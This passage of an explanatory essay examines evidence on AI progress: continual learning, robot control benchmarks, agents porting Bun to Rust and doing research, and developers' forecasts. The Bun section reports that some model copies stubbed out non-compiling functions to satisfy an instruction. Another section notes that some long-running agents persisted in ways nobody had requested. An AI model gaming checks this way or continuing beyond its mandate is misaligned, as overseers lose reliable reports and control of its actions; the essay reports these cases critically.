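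A third post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that notes will never be enough, because a learning algorithm may change a network's weights millions of times, and a model with fixed weights can't reproduce the result just by processing its input. A commenter replied that the model can also write, so it could leave itself a note on how to handle a certain bug next time.

The commenter is right about bugs, because the lesson fits in a sentence. Patel's editors are a harder case, because they probably couldn't write down most of what they know about what will appeal to his audience. Greenblatt thought that simple finetuning with some reinforcement learning would handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to do. If so, such jobs require a new product more than a scientific breakthrough. Companies might still be cautious about offering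 it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests on a model may no longer be valid once it keeps learning after release.

### What stronger models improve

Agents are quickly getting better at learning within one job as models get stronger, at least where they can test their work and get informative feedback. This doesn't seem to require a new kind of learning system. Remembering facts and decisions between jobs doesn't require one either, since agents can keep them in notes. Better models will probably write more careful notes and use them better, but none of these experiments tested this by running successive generations of models through the same changing stream of work.

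The experiments suggest that forgetting is a smaller obstacle to lasting skill than it looked a few years ago, since small models can now learn several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. But the researchers supplied worked examples or set tasks that a computer could grade repeatedly. At work, a person often gets one attempt and a vague comment from a colleague a week later. Greenblatt thinks people learn from such sparse feedback by judging their own work reliably and drawing a lot from each experience. He considers AI worse at both, but sees these as differences of degree that are already narrowing.

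Better general capability should help a model judge its own work. It is less clear whether it will let the model turn a handful of experiences into a lasting change in its weights, because that also depends on the training method. The case for a new method is strongest here, but that method could be added to today's language models, as self-distillation is, rather than replace them completely, as Sutton and Javed propose.

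## Experiments with robots: what a body adds and what it requires

Physical skills are among the hardest to put into written notes. A manual can explain how to fold a shirt, but the reader still has to practise, so most robotics companies train movement into a model's weights. Their results are relevant to two questions that people often confuse. One is whether a stronger language model makes a better robot, as the scaling view predicts. The other is whether controlling a body makes a model better at problems that don't involve one, which would mean embodiment adds to general capability.

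### From camera images to movements

Most of these companies use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces numbers that control the robot. It works in a loop:

1. A vision component converts each camera image into the same kind of numerical code that the language model uses for words.
2. The language model processes the images and the instruction together, usually with the current positions of the robot's joints.
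3. The model outputs one or more actions, such as how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it.
4. The robot's control software drives the motors, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop repeats.

Google established the design in July 2023 with a model called RT-2. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coke on a counter beside framed photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. RT-2 had learned her name and face from pretraining on web text and images, but it had to learn how to move an arm from robot data.

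Google DeepMind's system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) divides the work between a language model that plans and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls the robot's movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes two later Google releases, Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics, from October 2026, and the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November. Physical Intelligence makes a similar division inside one model, π0.7, which joins a language model with 4 billion weights to an "action expert" with 860 million that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

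Robot data is scarce because somebody has to produce it by operating a robot or wearing recording equipment. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that a robot's performance in new places followed a rough power law in the number of different environments and objects it had trained on, so each doubling removed a similar fraction of the remaining shortfall. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. This suggests that developers need varied data more than they need a lot of it, and varied data is expensive to collect. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence still offers its latest models for customers to fine-tune on data from their own robots.

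### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Andon Labs, which tests AI models in real settings, has a robot that can solve mathematics problems that nobody at the company can, but it keeps driving off the stairs when staff ask it to clean the office.

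Moravec's own explanation was that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find the older skills effortless and don't notice how complicated they are. Another common explanation is a lack of data, because the internet has plenty of text but hardly any records of the forces and joint angles people use when they move. Physical work also happens in real time, and many mistakes can't be undone.

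The paradox doesn't cover all movement. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). In the same article, Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that robots can do acrobatics that are very difficult for people, while picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult". Most physical jobs consist of handling things, which depends on what other objects do far more than running or dancing does.

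### Changing only the language model

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) ran different models on the same robot and software to test whether a better model makes a better robot. The experiment, at Andon Labs, used a wheeled robot so simple that it needed no VLA. The model chose commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take a photo", and existing software carried them out. Most of the tasks were parts of an errand: find the packages by the door, work out from a label which one contains butter, notice if the customer has moved, and wait until they have taken the butter. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks operated the same robot through a web page.

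The people completed 95% of the tasks on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, completed 40%, while GPT-5 completed 30% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. When the customer wasn't at the place marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where they were, while the people always did. Grok 4 announced a delivery and began docking six seconds later. These are failures of judgement and spatial planning, since the robot had no hands. All the models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how the newest ones would do.

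On 25 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark of how well language models control a humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that nine models controlled the same simulated humanoid by writing code, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. Three model families appear in two versions. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

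| Model family | Earlier version | Later version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) | 24.9 |
| GPT Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) | 20.6 |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) | 28.4 |

The newer version did much better in every family, and for Astra and Fable the two releases were less than three months apart. This is good evidence that a better model improves a robot's performance. It is weaker evidence that the improvement came from general capability, because the companies may have trained the later versions on robot simulations or three-dimensional design. Better programming would also have helped in this test.

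Another comparison shows how much results depend on the interface. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the same 240 attempts at simulated tasks with robot arms. Averaged across six kinds of task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 76% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 29%, although the two are less than a point apart on the Artificial Analysis humanoid. Some of Astra's instructions were worded differently, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra used the standard wording and also scored 76%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are both among the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks, so a high general score doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular robot set-up.

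Changing the software around one model can also have a large effect. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra used physical arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

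### General models against specialised ones

Until September 2026, language models mostly did the planning for robots and left the movements to other software. GPT-6 Astra can specify a gripper's positions. Nvidia tested it on 120 simulated tasks without any fine-tuning on robot data, and it succeeded in 74.8% of them. The best specialised model on the public leaderboard had 51.0%, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), though Nvidia didn't run that model itself. Each of Astra's successes cost about $36. A more direct way of using it reached 66.3% at about $2 per success, but the model still took an average of 18.6 seconds to decide on each action, while specialised models respond in milliseconds.

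Li and colleagues found a reason for the difference in success. They placed several objects in front of a simulated robot and replayed the scene with instructions that named each object in turn. Ten specialised models followed every instruction in 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, compared with the 16% expected from choosing at random. In 68% of the scenes, they moved the same object whichever one the instruction named. A GPT-6 agent followed every instruction in 44 of 50 scenes.

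The specialised models could make the movements, since nine of the ten did well on nearly all of the related training tasks. But each of those tasks had a single fixed goal, so a model could succeed without using the instruction. In three training tasks the researchers checked, the models tended to choose whichever object the demonstrations handled first. The failure therefore comes at least partly from narrow training, and other robot data might prevent it. Two of the ten models could already follow instructions about colour in some scenes.

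Specialised models do better where precision matters. On the RoboDojo benchmark, Astra struggled to insert tubes into a rack but excelled at tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. Astra briefly led the ranking because enough of the 42 tasks needed book smarts.

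The two kinds of model can also work together. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment on RoboDojo in which π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, proposed movements and Astra accepted, changed or rejected them. In some runs Astra also had notes and code it had prepared from recorded demonstrations.

| | No demonstrations | Notes from demonstrations |
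|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 29.7% |
| Astra reviewing π0.5's movements | 25.8% | 54.2% |

π0.5 alone managed 6.9%. Starting from Astra alone, the specialised model added 10 points and the notes added 14, but together they added 39. They were complements here, although the comparison isn't exact, because Astra reviewed four movements at a time in one version and two in the other. The review also mattered. When Astra only set goals and let π0.5 carry them out unchecked, success fell to 5.8%.

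Specialised models have improved too. According to Physical Intelligence's figures, reported by The Decoder, its model π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when using that robot for the first time. π0.7 was much less independent with an air fryer, succeeding in 5% of attempts unaided and 95% with step-by-step human guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). That task was less new than it seemed, because π0.7's training data included another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The company compared π0.7 only with its own earlier models.

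External tests on real robots gave lower figures for specialised models. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, ranked first on RoboChallenge, a set of 30 everyday tasks, with a success rate of 50.33%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). It was the only model above 50%.

### What changes with a real body

Simulations make slow models look more capable than they are, because the simulated world usually pauses until the model responds. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* therefore also tested Astra on eight real robots, ranging from single arms to a humanoid. Astra received written guidance but no demonstrations.

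| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

With so few trials, the true rates could be quite different. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the range of true rates that are compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n failures in n trials, the upper limit u is the solution of

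(1 − u)^n = 0.025

With 11 failures, u is about 28%, so the model might be able to insert a plug in one of every four attempts. The same method gives a success rate between 73% and nearly 100% for rigid objects. The two tasks clearly differ in difficulty, but we can conclude very little from the results for cloth.

In simulation, Astra often succeeded by trying again, and letting it take ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo. Retrying was more limited on real robots. Some collisions triggered a protective stop that ended the attempt, and an overheating torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to pick up an object and drop it elsewhere took over an hour.

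The limits of a body matter even in simulation. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark published on 28 November 2026, consists of 16 complete jobs in simulated places such as cafés, shops and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the results for nine models in two conditions. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. None of the models completed a job when they had to control a simulated robot with a torso and two arms. Reach, joint limits and awkward angles probably account for much of the difference, since the models and the jobs were the same.

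The models had the most trouble using the hands of the Artificial Analysis humanoid. All nine steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts with a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it. The best model scored 25 points higher than its predecessor, so stronger language models are raising the scores quickly, but so far mostly in the parts of the work that need the least dexterity.

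### Whether physical training improves other abilities

The philosophical case for embodiment implies that what a model learns from having a body should help it with other tasks. The best test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on robot data. The available comparisons are much less controlled, and they don't show a benefit.

Butter-Bench included Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google had trained further for reasoning about the physical world. It completed 27% of the tasks, while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that the extra training did not improve the practical judgement they were testing. But the gap is 4 runs out of 30, and Google hasn't said which Gemini model it trained further. If it used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the speed of ER 1.5 suggests, the extra training might have helped.

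Robot training can also damage what a model already knows. Google's researchers measured this in 2023 with PaLM-E, a family of language models trained further on images and robot data. The smallest, with 12 billion weights, lost 87% of its performance on tests of generating text, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only 4%. The robot data was a small part of the mixture, so it may not have caused most of the loss. The specialised models in *ManipScope* may have suffered a similar loss. Many of them started from models that had learned from language and images, yet they largely ignored their instructions after training on robot demonstrations. Li and colleagues caution that a wrong choice could also mean the model misperceived the objects.

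General training clearly helps with robots. Astra performed well in Nvidia's test without robot fine-tuning, although OpenAI may have included recordings of robots in Astra's original training. If a model can perform this well after learning from text, images and code, it doesn't need a body to acquire a good deal of physical competence. Training on robot data could still improve a model's general abilities. Such data is a tiny share of what large models learn from, and a benefit might appear only with much more of it.

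A body gave Astra a new way to get information. With one arm, it failed to put a flower in a vase because its wrist camera had no view of the opening. With two arms, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the vase, and then succeeded. Human demonstrations rarely include moving an arm to get a better view, because operators usually watch from where they are standing. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the second arm added a capacity without making the model more intelligent.

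### The remote-operation argument

Patel argues that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms. People need very little training to operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough and that robots lack a humanlike mind, in particular its ability to learn quickly. If robots could learn that way, he thinks, companies wouldn't have to visit a thousand homes to teach one to pick up dishes.

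Butter-Bench supports him well, because people who had never seen the building or the tasks outscored the best model by 55 points using the same commands on the same wheeled robot. An October 2024 event where Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks also supports him. According to Understanding AI, it is fairly clear that people were controlling the robots, so the hardware was good enough to serve drinks before the software was.

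The comparison is less fair for robots with hands. An operator standing nearby can see things that the robot's cameras can't, as with the vase, and needs far less time to think. Astra might react too slowly or see too little to complete a task that a person can, and a better way of learning wouldn't fix either problem.

Limited touch sensing may be another obstacle. People adjust their grip when they feel an object begin to slip, while many robots provide little force data. Astra had no direct measure of the load on one robot's fingers, which stalled during repeated grasps until the hand reached 62°C and the attempt stopped. Remote operators often can't feel what the robot touches either, yet they still fold most shirts, so touch can't be essential for all handling. It may still matter a lot for plugs, fragile dishes and other tasks that require careful force. If an operator also failed to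 insert the plug, that would suggest a hardware problem, whereas success using the robot's own cameras would suggest a problem with the model.

Reliability is a stronger objection. A successful demonstration shows that the hardware can do a task once, but a job requires it to do the task thousands of times, safely and cheaply. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, quotes a roboticist who thinks that solving the "robot brain" would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact. The best robotic hands on show there cost $50,000 each. According to Understanding Robots, Agility Robotics found that some of its older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of place. These problems don't refute Patel's claim about which part is missing for a given task, but they mean that a human-like learner alone wouldn't put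 robots to work in most homes.

The last reply is that operators need little training only because they have been handling objects since infancy, so a model may simply need comparable experience. Companies are now buying that experience. ChinaTalk reports that Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, has collected more than a million hours of real-world data and pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its recording grippers. That is more than eight times the roughly 117,000 hours a 20-year-old has been awake. If hours were all that mattered, the data gap would be nearly closed, so people evidently get more from each hour, perhaps because they choose their own actions and feel the results, or because evolution gave them a head start. Patel is probably right that robots need to learn more efficiently, but Astra's progress at handling rigid objects suggests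 that better general models can reduce that need.

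## Observations of AI agents at work

Most working agents have no body. They write code, run experiments and handle documents, and the companies that use them keep records of their work. Some of these tasks are too long or too vague for a benchmark. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

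### What a record of work can show

A successful job shows what a particular model can do with a given harness and amount of supervision, and a detailed record of the job also shows where people had to step in.

Without a control group, observations of agents at work can't show how much the model, the harness or the supervision contributed, because companies often change several of these at once, along with the tasks they delegate. Such observations can't show how the work would have gone without agents either. A company could have its staff do some randomly chosen tasks without AI, but the people who gain most from AI might refuse. Companies also have more reason to publicise an impressive job than an abandoned one, and the companies with the most detailed records often sell the agents.

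One way to classify a failure is to ask what would have prevented it:

- Better reasoning, if the agent had the information and time it needed but couldn't solve a step.
- Better memory, if it lacked something that it had read or worked out earlier.
- More sustained action, if it stopped or lost sight of the goal when it could still have made progress.
- Better judgement, if it could carry out the steps but chose the wrong ones, or accepted poor work as good enough.
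- Better organisation, if the agent had done its part and the work was waiting for a person, a computer or a decision.

These categories overlap. An agent that drops a promising idea after one weak test may have misjudged the test or may lack persistence, and its log could look the same either way.

### Eleven days of programming

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), its creator describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 in May 2026 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December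 2025.

He ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that divide a job among many copies of the model. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once. A typical piece of the job went through three steps:

1. One copy translated a file or fixed an error.
2. Two more copies, which saw only the changed code, looked for reasons why it was wrong.
3. A fourth copy applied the corrections.

None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among the copies. Other workflows then went through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. The tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the new version could be judged by the same standard as the old one. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

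Sumner accepted the new code into the project once it passed every test. He knows of 19 bugs that the translation introduced, all since fixed, and says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic has shipped the new version inside Claude Code since June. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version is in use.

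No copy of the model had to remember 11 days of work. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert common patterns, and Claude saved the conclusions as a guide for the other copies. Lists of errors showed what remained to be done. This simple external memory was enough because the job could be split into small pieces that a computer could check. Sumner kept the reviewers from seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote the code, because he thinks a model is biased towards accepting its own work. Sharing more memory between the copies could therefore have made the reviews worse.

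Sumner also read the workflows' output on most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, copies that shared a folder disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discard changes. That was a failure of organisation, since those commands can be sensible when one programmer works alone. Later, when told to get all the code to compile, some copies replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. This looks like poor judgement, because it met the wording of the request but defeated its purpose. He also told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits had stopped within hours.

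The port shows that a harness with little lasting memory and one supervisor can sustain work on a very large job. It doesn't show how much the new model contributed, because Sumner didn't run the same workflows with an older one. Translation is also an unusually well-specified task, since the old program already defines what the new one should do. Sumner made the decisions that couldn't be settled from the old code, such as whether to translate Bun all at once or piece by piece.

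### How much of the research agents lead

AI research is less well specified. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

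Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work that month, but did not reach level 5 in any area. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing them any sooner.

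The ratings are uncertain. Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias in Claude's favour would distort the estimated share of work it leads more than the change in that share over time.

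The threshold may exaggerate the trend. If Claude could almost lead many tasks in February, a modest improvement in the model or the harness could have moved many of them past the threshold at once. A change in how much the staff trusted Claude could have had the same effect.

To reach level 5, a system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Claude may be able to do this in some areas. But a company might reasonably forbid a model to deploy its own changes, however good its judgement is, and the index would then record a lower level of automation because of that rule, even if the model were capable of level 5.

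### When people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Their success rates on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

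Tasks of this length are well within METR's estimated time horizons for the best models. But METR's tasks have clear goals, while a researcher's request often leaves out a lot. An intervention that supplied a missing detail would suggest that the agent lacked memory or context, and one that corrected a bad decision would suggest a problem with its judgement or reasoning. The researcher might also have intervened after changing their mind, which would not be a failure by the agent. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the interventions by type.

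It also gave no comparable figure for people. A new researcher with a day's assignment would probably ask a question or two, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't do the work. The figure shows that people often step in on tasks of this length, but not how often the agents would fail if left alone. OpenAI could measure this by withholding help on a random sample of tasks.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research activity. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Agents may plan badly, or researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. To test this directly, researchers could give agents a research question and let them do all the work, including the planning.

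### Two research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness had six days, $3,000 of model use, time on powerful processors and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

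They rejected both, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents searched the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with logistics, such as a bug in the harness, so engineering was not the problem. Nine of 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

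The trouble began with the first setbacks to those ideas. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificially altered datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called a "huge leap". The agent did not change course in the remaining 110 hours.

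Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Any classification of these failures is a matter of interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or "epistemic lock-in" (an inability to let go of an early belief). For each failure, the table gives what the agent most likely lacked and a plausible alternative.

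| Failure | Most likely missing | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting ideas after small, weak tests | Judgement | Reasoning, since a few failures don't prove a general claim |
| Answering criticism with caveats | Reasoning, in the form of new ideas | Judgement about which criticisms mattered |
| Never restarting with a new approach | Judgement | Sustained action |
| Leaving time and money unused | Sustained action | Judgement about how much an agent can do in an hour |
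| Breaking rules on length and exploration time | Memory of the instructions | Judgement, if the rules were still in view |

Memory loss explains relatively little of the agents' failures. A bug in OpenClaw forced them to restart with only their files and a short summary, 14 times in one run and five in the other, yet both runs failed in the same ways. Two runs on different questions prove little, and the one with more restarts did get the lower score. But the reviewers repeated their main objections round after round, so the agents could have concluded that the project had to change without remembering earlier rounds.

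The harness had a clearer effect, though the research still fell short. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using a loop that restarted the model whenever it stopped early. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money going through different hypotheses, so it could afford only a few weak tests of the best one. It did find a real dataset where the data had changed, an improvement on the artificial ones. The loop made the agent persist, but the agent still divided its effort badly. Developers also reported during 2026 that some long-running agents persisted in ways nobody had requested, which suggests that training can produce agency without anyone designing it in.

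More reasoning helped somewhat, as the scaling view predicts. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 produced worse literature reviews and much worse writing. But extra reasoning didn't remove the main failures. After the trial runs, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness. Although Fable 5 is a stronger model, it made much the same mistake as the agents it was trying to fix, making sweeping changes based on a single example.

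The study is limited to two questions. The reviewers had worked on these questions for months and may have preferred their own approaches. They also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or anything newer.

In OpenAI's October mathematics results, by contrast, a single prompt was apparently enough for nearly every paper. An open problem in mathematics usually specifies what would count as an answer, and others can check the proof. The agents in this study had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when they had enough of it. OpenAI's model is probably much stronger than Opus 4.8, so general capability may explain part of the difference. But the agents mostly failed after showing that they could do the technical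 work, which suggests that judgement limited them more than technical ability did.

It is harder to say whether judgement will improve with general capability or needs something added. On the scaling view, a better model should recognise a weak experiment, just as it recognises a weak proof. Patel would probably reply that researchers learn what a good project looks like from years of having their own papers rejected, experience that present models don't retain. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by giving research questions to an older and a newer model, each with and without a record of its earlier projects and their reviews. The questions would have to be new, because one of the original papers is now public.

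### Work that waits for people

An agent can do its part well and still make little difference to the final output. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

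Here p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took 60% of a project and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. The real figure could be lower, because more code means more to review.

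The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about how much faster AI research is going. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain the company had observed from Mythos, one of its models. If that gain was fourfold, the staff would have to become 40 times as productive. The essay's own guess is that five times would be enough.

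In Amdahl's formula, a fairly small difference in p, the share of the time that the staff's work took, explains the seemingly wide gap between these estimates. A fortyfold gain in the speed of that work doubles the total speed if p is 51%, and a fivefold gain does so if p is 63%. The formula is too simple for a real laboratory, where researchers can reorganise their work around the tasks that have become faster, but it does show why measurements of individual productivity are a poor guide to the laboratory's overall pace.

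METR investigated that pace inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers. If this is right, the essay's fivefold guess looks more plausible than a fortyfold requirement, at least for well-specified tasks. But METR compared the company with its own past, so the 80% figure is an informed guess.

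METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work, because those tasks could be the less important ones.

Counts of activity are an even less direct measure of results. The Next Web reports that Claude Code was making 2.6 million commits a week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A commit is a saved set of changes, which can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a new product. The Bun port involved more than 6,000 commits and added about a million lines, but its main purpose was to make the program crash less while otherwise behaving as before. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code switched to the new version.

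Human review is a bottleneck partly because the models' judgement is limited. Sumner relied on the tests and the AI reviewers instead of reading a million lines of code, though he checked that the reviewers were catching real mistakes and read a good deal of the code himself. Other teams could do the same if they had tests as thorough as Bun's, or if they trusted a model's judgement enough to do without such tests. Better judgement would therefore leave people with less to review, as well as improve the agents' own work.

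Computing power limits AI agents however good their judgement and memory are, because they still have to wait for training runs to finish. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than at any other time since tracking began in January 2025, but their supply of computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase. The company says computing power may become a more important constraint as others ease.

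## What developers and forecasters expect, and what they fund

The people who decide how to use AI developers' computing power have seen experiments that outsiders haven't, so their forecasts and spending are evidence about which methods still have room to improve. But they also have companies to fund, policies to promote and reputations to protect.

### Developers who expect present methods to carry on

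The newest statements come from a dispute over pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Lower is better. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

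Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, argued on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is a useful research tool but misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives his scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

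| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text.

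On 30 November Dario Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He also said he was postponing pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also due to buy them that day. Warning that a product may soon be extraordinarily powerful can help sell it. The blog points out that outsiders can't check whether the delay happened.

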